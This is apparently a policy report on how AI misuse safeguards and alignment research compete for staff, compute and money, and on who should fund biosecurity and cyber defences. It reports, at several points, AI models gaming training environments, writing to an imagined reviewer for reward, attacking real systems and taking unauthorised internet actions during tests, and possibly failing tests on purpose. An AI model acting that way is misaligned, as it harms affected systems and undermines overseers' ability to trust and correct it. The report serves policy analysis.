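Other specialists would find it harder to move between the two fields. A virologist can recognise a disguised question about growing a virus, and a fraud investigator can tell that ten accounts belong to one criminal, but neither skill is much use for finding out whether a model behaves well only because it has learned to recognise tests. A theorist who tries to prove that a training method is safe would be equally unsuited to checking customers' identities.

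Even jobs that look alike can need different knowledge. Misuse reviewers read conversations that software has flagged as suspicious. Alignment staff now do something similar with training environments, the artificial tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how software flags environments that a model could pass by cheating, and a person then decides whether the warning is right. By the spring of 2026, faulty environments were appearing faster than Anthropic could remove or fix them, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. A software engineer could learn this job quickly, but a virologist probably could not, because it requires seeing how a program could pass its tests without working correctly.

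The two fields therefore compete mainly for machine-learning researchers, engineers and managers. Hiring one of them for misuse work costs alignment something only if that person would otherwise have worked on alignment. Let d be the share of safeguards recruits of whom this is true:

net gain from one safeguards hire = value against misuse − d × value of an alignment researcher

In the hypothetical case where safeguards address a quarter of misuse risk, an alignment researcher reduces total risk three times as much as a safeguards researcher if both fields are the same size. Hiring one more safeguards researcher therefore reduces total risk as long as d, the number of alignment researchers lost per safeguards hire, is below a third. If nine in ten recruits would otherwise have built advertising software, the hiring does good overall. If the company recruits mostly from alignment fellowships,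 it probably does harm.

Nobody appears to have measured d, but the field's growth shows that the pool of people is not fixed. One estimate posted on a forum put the number of full-time workers in technical AI safety at about 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025, so at least half of the 2025 workforce must have arrived within three years. Non-technical work, such as policy, grew from about 100 people to 500.

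Some people expected projects and supervisors for newcomers to run out before other resources did. A participant in the discussion with Greenblatt thought AI safety might employ 10,000 researchers by the end of the decade, too many for the few research directions that were popular at the time. Work on resisting jailbreaks would give some of them useful work, though the participant did not want it to exceed 5% or 10% of the field's research. If alignment research cannot absorb more beginners, it loses little when some of them work on misuse instead.

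Coefficient Giving's experience in 2026 suggests the opposite, a shortage of people. Both views could be right if experienced leaders are scarce while beginners have nobody to work under. In that case, alignment research loses the most when a senior researcher is hired to run a safeguards team, because she could otherwise have supervised several newcomers. Foundations can pay higher salaries to attract more people, as Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to do, but this adds nobody to the field if the new employee comes from another safety team.

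### What headcounts show

In a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated how many people work on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports her estimate as about 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. It adds that OpenAI reportedly had about 200 safety staff and xAI two or three.

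These numbers cannot show how the companies divide their staff between misuse and alignment. Mentat points out that the count doesn't define "safety", although alignment research, testing by mock attackers, policy, and policing users are different jobs. The total would be 373 whether 300 of those people policed users, leaving alignment badly understaffed, or did alignment research, leaving safeguards badly understaffed.

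The count is more useful for comparing safety with everything else the companies do. Moving one in 28 of their other employees into safety would double the safety staff without taking anyone from misuse safeguards or alignment research. Many of those employees, such as salespeople and accountants, could not do the work, but thousands of others presumably could.

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently given commercial hiring a higher priority. Epoch AI analysed their job advertisements and found that over a year the share for sales and related work rose from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. The increase was concentrated in technical jobs helping customers use AI, which suit some of the engineers that safety teams want. A safety team that loses a candidate is therefore more likely to lose them to a commercial team than to the other safety field.

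### The argument from commercial motive

Someone who could work on either misuse safeguards or alignment might ask what would happen if she turned one of the jobs down. Greenblatt has pointed out that serious harm from misuse would threaten an AI company's commercial success, so the company has good reason to invest heavily in preventing it. If the company would fill the safeguards job without her, she adds only the difference between her work and the next candidate's.

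Suppose a researcher is choosing between a safeguards job and an alignment job. If she turns down the safeguards job, the next candidate will be 90% as productive as she would be, but the alignment job will stay empty without her. She therefore adds only a tenth of the value of her safeguards work but the full value of her alignment work, so she should choose alignment unless the safeguards job is worth more than ten times as much. This argument is powerful if companies pay for safeguards on their own initiative and neglect alignment, but neither assumption is entirely true.

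Companies also have commercial reasons to want obedient agents. A customer who lets an agent manage a company's accounts wants it to follow its instructions and report its mistakes. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model fell short on both. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat, and restored them only after repairs.

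A reputation for safety can also help with recruitment. After OpenAI's disputes over safety in 2024, Lazzaro (2024) wrote in Fortune that falling trust in the company might be helping rivals such as Anthropic attract researchers.

These motives are weaker for failures that a company does not see before it sells a model, because customers cannot easily reward it for finding failures they do not know about. After its agents attacked real computer systems during cyber tests in 2026, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, but says the most worrying behaviour is still difficult to find in advance.

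Commercial motive has not ensured good safeguards either. Anthropic began releasing models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, those classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic did not notice the gap for eleven months and later raised its past estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

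The gap shows that a company with a strong commercial and public commitment to safeguards can overlook a large group of users for most of a year, though it does not show that any contractor wanted a weapon. Checking which users the safeguards miss is dull work, and a careful person might have done it much better than the next candidate for the job. Other companies more obviously spend too little on safeguards, since testers can still get past the protections on some of their latest models in half an hour.

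Companies also would not bear all the losses from a catastrophe. A company can lose no more than it owns, while an outbreak could kill many thousands of people and cost the world more than any company is worth. The company might even escape blame if investigators could not tell which model an attacker had used. Even a well-run company therefore has too little incentive to prevent the worst kinds of misuse.

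The argument does give a good reason to avoid a job that any competent engineer would fill, such as making a working classifier slightly cheaper to run. But it applies equally to an alignment job aimed mainly at stopping a chatbot from annoying customers. Someone who wants to benefit the public should ask whether the company would notice within a year if nobody did the work, because if it would, it will probably hire somebody anyway.

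### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Alignment researchers compete for computing power as well as staff, because they need to train and test models. In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to aligning superintelligence. The new Superalignment team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, aimed to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then run it on a large scale.

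OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), which cited about six people who knew the team's work, reported that the team never received close to the promised 20% and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, moving its roughly 25 remaining members to other jobs. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware.

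OpenAI's promise was vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the total in the fourth. If the New Yorker's figure is annual, it fits the last reading, so OpenAI could have claimed to be on schedule until it disbanded the team. The announcement also promised the 20% to the problem, which OpenAI expected many teams to work on, so the team's share is an imperfect measure of what OpenAI delivered.

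Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power, and five of the sources supported his account. They said the problem worsened after Sutskever voted in November 2023 to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

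The episode is strong evidence that an AI company can deny alignment research the resources it needs, but weak evidence that misuse work was the cause. Leike blamed "shiny products". In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI had listed misuse among the problems that other staff were already addressing, but none of Kahn's sources claimed that those staff received the chips that the alignment researchers were refused.

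In OpenAI's response, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, promised rigorous testing and world-class security, which Kahn took as a shift from theoretical work on future systems towards testing models already in development. Such testing can look for either misuse or misalignment, so the shift was mainly from distant dangers to nearer ones. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had folded the team into its wider research organisation. That could bring alignment researchers closer to the company's main models, but it also makes the researchers harder for outsiders to count.

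Misuse classifiers could in principle take computing power from alignment research. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and uses 50 to answer customers. Anthropic's first classifiers, which increased the computing power needed to run a model by 23.7%, would need about 12 more units, several times what the Superalignment team reportedly received. The 2026 design adds roughly 1%, or half a unit. A company that had to find 12 units might well have cut research, but half a unit is too little to explain a shortage of chips for alignment. Because the cost of classifiers rises with sales, customers' payments can also cover it, whereas a long alignment experiment may never earn anything.

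Computing power is becoming more valuable to alignment research because it can now replace some staff. For failures that existing tests can score, like those in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the shortage may become one of chips rather than people. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures are too rare or too new for anyone to have built a test. Researchers still have to find these failures, so the skills alignment research most needs may differ even more from those of an engineer who trains classifiers.

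### Anthropic's transfer of engineers

In an emergency, an AI company can move staff to security from product development and model training. Anthropic did this after concluding in early April 2026 that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers also left pretraining and reinforcement learning, two stages of training that make models more capable, to work on safeguards and security.

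The transfer was temporary, and Anthropic did not describe it publicly until 31 August. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. During the effort, Anthropic removed standing access to model weights from many people and programs, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Both measures also guard against misaligned models, so the effort was not purely misuse work.

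The 150 engineers equalled two fifths of the total Olson counted across all four companies. They had been working on products, so in the terms used above, d was close to zero for them. The episode shows that a company can expand security and safeguards quickly without taking alignment researchers, if it is willing to delay products. However, Anthropic says security took priority over other work, "including research", where necessary, and does not say whether any alignment research stopped. The company was also describing its own conduct after embarrassing incidents, so it had reason to emphasise the sacrifice.

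In the same month, Anthropic was repairing its training environments to discourage cheating, so it increased its misuse and alignment work at the same time. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets separate goals for security, safeguards and alignment, and warns that many of them need efforts across the whole company. Coordinating this work across departments will take managers' time even when each field has its own engineers.

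That summer, an alignment failure interrupted misuse work. Anthropic had outside testers run its models without cyber safeguards to find out how much they could help a hacker. Some of the models attacked real computer systems, and Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models. Before resuming, it built a classifier that stops a model from trying to escape and asked testers to confirm that every task had a solution. A company that neglects alignment may therefore find it harder to measure misuse, because its models are unsafe to test.

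Commercial pressure threatens both fields. Goldman (2026) notes in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* that Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a new model just because it does not yet know how to make that model safe. Faster releases leave less time to test for misuse and misalignment.

### From Safety Institute to Security Institute

Some people in AI safety fear that officials will spend all their limited time on threats from terrorists and hackers. Britain seemed to provide an example on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the Institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual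 abuse. All of these are kinds of misuse. The Institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse, in partnership with the Home Office.

Alignment remained in the government's plans. In a ministerial statement on the same day as Kyle's letter, the government said that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The government dropped other subjects. Fortune (2025) reported that the Institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and that its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

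Kyle insisted that the work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The experts in that article worried about the loss of work on bias, which is a real drawback of the change but has little to do with alignment research.

The Institute's later work supports Kyle's assurance on alignment. It leads the Alignment Project, and its cyber tests have also exposed misaligned behaviour. In August 2026, it reported that during one of its tests Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of actions on the live internet that the testers had not authorised, although they had deliberately given it internet access.

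This case counts against the claim that a government which emphasises misuse will abandon alignment. A government that hires skilled testers to study hacking can also use them to study what an AI agent does unprompted. The case does not prove that the new name helped alignment, because the Institute might have done even more of this work under its old name, though its budget might also have been smaller.

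### Whether rules favour misuse

Misuse could still attract more official attention if it is easier to write into rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers both misuse and loss of control. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The same threshold applies whether the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

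When a company has to decide whether a particular model is dangerous, it can assess the risk of misuse more precisely than the risk of losing control of the model. A laboratory trial can at least measure how many more people succeed at a task with the model's help than without it. No comparable trial can show how likely the model is to escape control, partly because a misaligned model could fail the tests on purpose.

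Anthropic rates both dangers in words, which hides this difference. ai.rud.is reports that in August 2026 the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and that it rated none of its four main categories higher than "low". It had set the "very low" rating in February, before the first break-in by its models in April, so an official who relied on that rating would have had little warning of the break-in.

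Dangers that are easier to measure can attract staff as well as attention. If a law requires companies to test for biological uplift but only asks them to consider loss of control, they must hire people to run the tests but can meet the other requirement by writing a few pages. This could plausibly move staff from alignment to misuse, though nobody appears to have shown that it has. Developing better alignment tests would be a more useful remedy than weakening the biological rules.

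### Distraction or support

People who think concern about misuse helps win political support for alignment research expect officials to respond first to dangers they already understand. Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, argues that rival parties can support alignment more easily when it is presented as a matter of national security. He thinks everyone can agree on preventing engineered pandemics, attacks on power grids and loss of control over AI. He proposes an international fund for alignment research and calculates that if 11 countries each contributed 1% of their public research spending, worldwide spending on alignment research would rise almost tenfold.

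Fox acknowledges that his figures are rough. His estimate that current spending is less than $400 million a year includes a generous margin for error. He also counts resistance to jailbreaks as alignment research, so his fund could spend much of its money on work that falls under misuse safeguards in this report. A minister who wanted quick results might prefer that, and much of the money that supporters of alignment had won would then go to the other field. They could prevent this by reserving part of the fund for research on systems that nobody can fully supervise.

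Whether misuse work wins support for alignment also depends on the kind of work. Another participant in the discussion with Greenblatt thought the best reason to do misuse work might be its effect on policy, since governments will regulate dangerous models only once somebody has shown that they are frightening. Someone else agreed, but replied that this is a reason to test for dangerous abilities, not to build better safeguards. A successful classifier may even make officials less worried. A person who takes up misuse work to win support for alignment would therefore do better in a job measuring danger, ideally at an organisation that publishes its results.

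Events in 2026 gave some support to this view. Anthropic's cyber tests were meant to measure misuse, but the break-ins led members of the US Congress to ask about alignment, including whether a developer can trust a model's reasoning. In a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, they criticised the company for taking about three months to discover the earliest incident. They also objected that Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a harmful software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but then persuaded itself that they were simulated.

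The letter does not show that Congress will fund alignment research or legislate on it. Misuse may still push alignment aside in a short hearing, especially after a terrorist attack. But other disputes took up more of American AI policy in 2026. Leicht's *The Flood* describes the Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would turn the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI into federal law and strengthen the government's AI testing centre. In exchange, it would override many state laws on AI development.

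Prominent safety groups opposed the draft because of that exchange. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan that attacked the loss of state powers and ignored the draft's safety measures. Leicht, who liked the draft, thinks the groups were constrained by their alliance with labour unions, child-safety campaigners and populists, most of whom would never accept such a deal for the sake of AI safety alone. He concedes that the bill would probably have failed anyway. Its safety measures would have helped work on both misuse and alignment, but they received less attention than the dispute over whether states or the federal government should regulate AI.

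## Whether biosecurity and cybersecurity budgets should pay

Some people in AI safety propose that biosecurity and cybersecurity budgets pay for misuse work, which would then compete less with alignment for money and staff. They argue that an epidemic spreads the same way, and a vaccine works equally well, whether a chatbot or a university taught the attacker to grow the virus. Downstream defences such as vaccines can therefore also protect against attackers who use no AI, or who run an open-weight model on their own computers. Supporters add that established agencies have decades of experience with such attacks and far larger budgets than AI safety foundations.

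The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that the main defences against misuse have to be downstream of the model, because it usually lacks the context to determine how its answer will be used. In their example, an attacker uses AI to write a phishing email that tricks an employee into giving away a password. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can still stop the attack, and companies spent decades improving them against emails written by people. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend controls on buying materials.

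Their argument is strongest where harmful requests look like harmless ones, and in biology that depends on who is asking. In *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks*, Sørensen (2026) describes Denmark's latest official assessment of man-made biological threats, which found that AI gives limited help to people without professional training but significant help to competent ones. A trained attacker can ask only routine laboratory questions, such as how to keep a sample stable, whereas a beginner has to ask about the dangerous steps outright.

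Although Narayanan and Kapoor accept that model safeguards can hinder casual attackers, they also call the safeguards' weakness inherent and unlikely to be fixable. That now looks too strong for biology, where the best safeguards delay an expert for hours instead of minutes.

### A biological attack from advice to response

Suppose a small group with some laboratory training wants to start an epidemic and asks an AI system for advice. If the group uses a commercial service, the developer can refuse, report the conversation or close the account, but nobody can do any of this if the group has downloaded an open-weight model. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra says her team found it trivial and cheap to remove the safeguards from several open-weight models comparable in ability to the leading models.

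The group then needs materials. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* calls synthetic DNA the best place to block an attack, because almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen depends on it. Companies that make DNA to order can check both the sequence and the customer, and a government can require them to. An AI developer can't make these checks because it never sees the order. Price has become a much weaker obstacle. IFP says scientists spent $300,000 making the poliovirus genome in 2002, and the materials would now cost less than $1,000.

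Screening also has weaknesses. According to Sørensen, the Danish assessment warns that companies take part voluntarily and that their software has missed deliberately suspicious orders from researchers. In October 2025, a team led by Eric Horvitz at Microsoft showed that AI design tools could rewrite known toxins to get past the software. The team gave the screening companies a fix before publishing. Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* that neither a DNA supplier nor a regulator can easily tell whether somebody designed a new sequence for a safe purpose. They propose that design tools keep a tamper-evident record of how each sequence came about. The DNA supplier could check that record only if the tool's developer had built it in, so even this downstream defence would need help from AI developers.

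Once it has the materials, the group must grow the organism, test it and turn it into a weapon. Laboratory managers, equipment suppliers and the police can intervene during these steps. The Danish assessment uses the term "operative pressure" for measures that force attackers to work in secret and in poor conditions. Members of the Aum Shinrikyo sect repeatedly broke off their work on biological weapons because they feared the police were coming. Danish law also requires researchers who develop certain techniques with both peaceful and harmful uses to ask the authorities whether they need a licence.

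If the group releases the pathogen, doctors must recognise the outbreak and public health agencies must contain it. The UK government's progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), describes a hospital project that tests patients' samples for the genetic material of any microbe. It identified the cause of severe respiratory illness in seven hours on average, compared with two to three days for standard tests. Doctors can also use it to identify natural viruses. Investigators would meanwhile try to find the attackers, and an AI developer could help if the group had used its service and the developer had kept the records.

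A downstream defence such as DNA screening can reach more of the risk than safeguards on AI models can. Suppose, for illustration, that screening stops half of all attackers, and safeguards stop half of those who use well-guarded commercial models. If a quarter of attackers use such models, safeguards alone stop one attacker in eight, while screening alone stops one in two. If the two work independently, adding safeguards to existing screening stops only another one in sixteen of all attackers. A funder who expects governments to improve screening should therefore value safeguards less than one who does not.

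### A cyberattack from flaw to patch

In October 2026, researchers warned of a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* reports that several governments took official websites offline until they could repair them. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that in the same week, governments and companies rushed to patch two critical flaws that AI had helped to find.

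An AI developer has some control over who finds a software flaw first. It can reserve its model's strongest hacking abilities for vetted customers and give early access to the people who maintain important software. But it cannot stop somebody from finding the same flaw with another company's model or without AI.

After a researcher reports a software flaw, the maintainers write a patch, and everyone who runs the software has to install it. An attacker can study the patch to find the flaw, so a hospital that takes three weeks to install it may be in more danger after the announcement than before. A government cybersecurity agency can warn the hospital or pay for technicians. The AI developer can do little at this point unless the attacker is using its service. It can then close the account, as Anthropic did with the GTG-1002 spies. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid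 rising threat concerns* said nobody had reported a successful attack through the PHP flaw at the time.

Safeguards can also hinder cyber defence. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Google uses language models to find flaws in open-source software so that people can fix them. If developers trained every model to refuse this work, defenders would lose a useful tool, while determined attackers could train their own models. The case for downstream spending is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological attacks, because far more people have a legitimate need to find software flaws than to enhance a virus.

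Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same defences to protect people from misaligned AI. The July attack on Hugging Face partly supports this, since better security there would have helped whatever the agents' motives were. If they are right, cybersecurity budgets could also pay for some of the protection against misalignment. But better security would not help developers find out whether their models are honest.

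### What only an AI developer can do

Defending against either kind of attack involves a few tasks that only the AI developer can carry out, such as retraining a closed model, seeing what its customers ask and deciding who gets access. A health ministry can order a company to run a classifier, and a foundation can pay for research on a better one, but neither can run it on the company's traffic. Few people in the debate seem to want taxpayers to subsidize AI companies by funding the developer's own tasks, so the disagreement is over who should pay for research, outside testing and defenses against attackers who have already gotten an answer from a model.

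Some safeguards depend on both AI developers and other organisations. Suppose an AI company sees a slightly worrying conversation, and a DNA supplier receives an order that is unusual but allowed. Neither has enough reason to call the police, but someone who could see both records and knew they involved the same person might. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which summarises a RAND report, says that combining such signals takes central infrastructure that no single organisation can provide. A government is better placed than a foundation to run this infrastructure because it can give companies legal protection when they share customers' data and can investigate what they report.

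### What public budgets cover

Public spending is hard to judge from its totals, and the British figures are an example. The table combines commitments in the UK government's July 2026 report with some from the October package described in CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*.

| British commitment | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National biosecurity centres | Over £1.83 billion | Laboratories at Weybridge, Porton Down and Harwell |
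| Pandemic Preparedness Strategy | About £1 billion | Vaccines, treatments, surveillance and testing |
| Biosecurity innovation | £15 million | New ways to fill critical gaps |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Using AI to detect and counter biological threats |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million extra | Testing advanced models |
| New cyber defence projects | £130 million | Finding flaws in essential systems and defending against attacks |

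Most of these pledges cover several years, so they aren't directly comparable with a foundation's annual grants. The pandemic strategy runs to 2030. If the government spread the £1 billion evenly over five years, it would spend about $270 million a year. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants were on pace to reach about $217 million in 2026. The £130 million for new cyber projects, about $174 million, is roughly a sixth of the nominal value of OpenAI's cyberdefence pledge, although it adds to what Britain's cybersecurity agencies already spend. Public budgets are larger overall, but the new public money for a particular task can be close to what private funders provide.

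The biosecurity total also covers much that has nothing to do with AI. The July report lists the eradication of the Colorado beetle, a potato pest, among the year's achievements, and includes a promise of vet visits to poultry farmers to help keep out bird flu. These are sensible uses of a biosecurity budget, but they don't make it harder to order dangerous DNA.

British guidance on screening DNA orders was still voluntary in July, and the government gave itself 12 months to decide whether to make it mandatory. *AI and biotechnology* (2026), from the German parliament's technology assessment office (TAB), includes mandatory checks among its suggested precautions. Another billion pounds for laboratories would not fill this gap, because Britain mainly lacks a rule and people to enforce it. Where new tools are needed, the sums can be small. UK Defence Innovation's *Defending against biological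 threats* offered up to £2 million for ideas to detect, prevent or respond to biological risks, about a thousandth of the amount for the national centres.

To judge how neglected a project is, a foundation should therefore look for spending on the same task, whatever budget it comes from. This can also show that a task is less neglected than it looks. The hospital project that identifies microbes in seven hours would help against an AI-assisted attack, but it would not appear in a list of spending on AI misuse.

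CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* urges US lawmakers to fund the national standards agency, NIST, and the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, in proportion to their responsibilities. Some biosecurity specialists already want their field's money to pay for AI work. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) made AI its sixteenth technology priority and called for American investment in testing models and improving safeguards, as well as in surveillance and medicines. This supports the case for using biosecurity budgets, but Congress still has to provide the money.

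### Whether the agencies could and would do it

One reply is that health and security agencies know little about AI and cannot access the most capable models. Berke and colleagues partly support this, as they think agencies' limited capacity to review design records would be a bigger obstacle to their proposal than any technical problem. Reid observes that the British government has been setting up new AI bodies outside its existing departments, which suggests it does not expect those departments to manage alone.

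The UK AI Security Institute shows that a government can hire skilled testers and get early access to models. A shortage of AI specialists is therefore a reason to spend public money on hiring them, not a reason for AI safety foundations to pay indefinitely. Access is harder to secure, because a company that grants it voluntarily can also withdraw it.

Another reply is that public budgets may shrink. Britain added money in October 2026, but a later government can cut a multi-year pledge, and a country that neglects its health agencies will not start protecting people because a foundation thinks it should. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that governments that fail to invest in resilience may be forced into controls on AI that cost more and work less well. That gives officials a reason to spend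 now, but a foundation still has to predict whether they will.

Suppose a foundation can fund a DNA screening project, and there is a 70% chance that the government would fund it otherwise. The grant is then worth only 30% of what the project achieves, so an alignment project that achieves half as much but has no other possible funder would be the better choice. If the chance of government funding were 40%, the screening grant would be worth 60% and would be the better choice.

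This calculation leaves out delay. If the government would eventually pay but take two years to decide, a foundation could fund a trial of the new screening software now and leave the running costs to the government. Officials may postpone their own funding if a donor is already paying, so the foundation should agree an end date with them first.

### Charging those who create the risk

Some people think AI companies should be made to pay because they profit from models that raise the risk. The companies can afford to pay a lot. CNA notes that Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses in the previous year, about 15 times the whole British package.

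Suppose, for illustration, that a model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an outbreak that would cost the world $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $100 million a year. If the company had to pay a charge of that amount, and could reduce it by making the model safer, it would have reason to adopt any safeguard that removed the risk for less. The charge would also raise the price for the model's customers, who now get the benefit while everyone else shares the danger.

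The weak point is the 1 in 10,000 figure, which nobody can estimate reliably. If it is off by a factor of ten, the right charge would be $10 million or $1 billion. Developers of open-weight models would also be hard to charge, since they may be abroad and may earn nothing from the copies that attackers use. Charging only the developers of closed models could drive customers towards models with weaker protection.

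AI companies are also only one source of the risk. DNA suppliers and makers of laboratory equipment profit from selling things an attacker needs, and most epidemics so far have had natural causes. Charging AI companies for all of a country's vaccine factories would be unfair. A reasonable share would cover the risk their models add, plus the cost of inspecting them.

OpenAI's Sam Altman has said of dangers such as new biological threats that "No company can sufficiently mitigate these on their own" (TechRadar). He is right that OpenAI cannot do all the work, such as vaccinating a country. But the government could do the vaccinating and charge OpenAI part of the cost. A compulsory charge would also let the government choose how to spend the money, instead of leaving that choice to the company as a voluntary donation can.

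### How institutions are dividing the work

RAND (2026) published a strategy in August that assigns work to both AI developers and others. It proposes nine measures against biological attacks:

- three that restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, including safeguards for open-weight models and vetted access to sensitive systems
- one that expands the screening of biological materials and the people who buy them
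- two that detect misuse, by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs between companies and governments
- three that discourage attacks through early warning, tracing the attacker and responding quickly to outbreaks

By a rough count, the five measures for access and detection need AI developers to take part, while the other four depend mainly on suppliers and governments, so no single budget could sensibly pay for all nine. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) gives priority to a similar mix, including filters for biological design tools and rewards for finding flaws in AI systems, as well as disease surveillance and better enforcement of existing controls on materials.

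RAND wants several layers of defense because attackers differ. Cutting off materials may be enough to stop a lone individual. A state can make its own, but RAND expects that higher costs or a greater chance of being caught might deter it. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) points out that the strategy also treats public health preparation as a deterrent, since an attacker has less to gain if the target can contain the outbreak quickly. Health budgets can therefore help prevent attacks as well as respond to them. This deterrent is less likely to work on a person who would be satisfied with killing a few hundred people.

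The strategy also includes controls on biological data and tools from universities, which usually share them freely. Guerra told Axios that there is good reason for this openness, and she proposed levels of access so that legitimate scientists could still use the most sensitive data. Someone would have to vet those scientists, and neither an AI company's safeguards team nor a hospital is an obvious choice. RAND also says that several of its measures would be much less effective if the United States acted alone.

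Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, announced in October, combines £100 million of public money with help from AI companies. According to the government's announcement, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. The lab will start with downstream defences, namely earlier detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments.

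The arrangement removes the objection that biosecurity specialists cannot get access to advanced models. But the headline total of £300 million overstates what the lab can spend, because it includes model credits, which cannot pay for staff or equipment. The credits also probably cost the companies less than their face value, since the price to customers normally includes a profit. Unless other donors contribute, the £100 million of public money will have to cover most of the staff and equipment. The government wants philanthropic money for the lab, so the lab could end up seeking grants from AI safety foundations instead of relieving them of some costs.

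The lab's independence is also a concern. It will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, but up to two thirds of its initial support will come from two companies whose models are part of the risk. Its staff might hesitate to publish a finding that embarrassed a company whose models they needed for their research. The government and the companies also have close ties. Matt Clifford, whose praise for the lab Reid quotes, leads international affairs at Anthropic and used to advise the Prime Minister on AI. None of this is evidence that either company has influenced the lab's work.

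The concern would be more serious if the lab decided whether a model was safe to sell. But the AI Security Institute does the government's model testing, and its £120 million increase came from public funds. For vaccine research, the main danger is probably that the lab would depend on tools it could lose. The government could reduce that danger by publishing the terms and getting the companies to guarantee access for several years. Google DeepMind is also a partner and will look into providing its own models, which would give the lab an alternative.

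### Who would pay for each task

The table compares three positions on who should pay. People who prioritise alignment could accept either of the positions in the last two columns, because both leave AI safety grants free for alignment. Those who think the fields complement each other might still let these grants pay for testing and monitoring that also work against misaligned agents.

| Task | Who can do it | Payer if AI safety funders put misuse first | Payer if other budgets should cover misuse | Payer if those who create the risk should pay |
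|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run classifiers and monitor accounts | AI developer | AI developer, with grants for research | AI developer | AI developer |
| Test safeguards independently | Government institutes and outside testers | AI safety foundations | Government security budget | AI developers, through a compulsory charge |
| Screen DNA orders | DNA suppliers, under government rules | AI safety foundations, for better methods | Biosecurity budget | DNA suppliers and developers of design tools |
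| Combine warning signs from several companies | A public agency | AI safety foundations, for a trial | Biosecurity budget | AI developers and DNA suppliers |
| Detect and contain outbreaks | Health agencies and drug companies | Government, with grants for neglected tools | Biosecurity budget | Government, with a share from AI developers |
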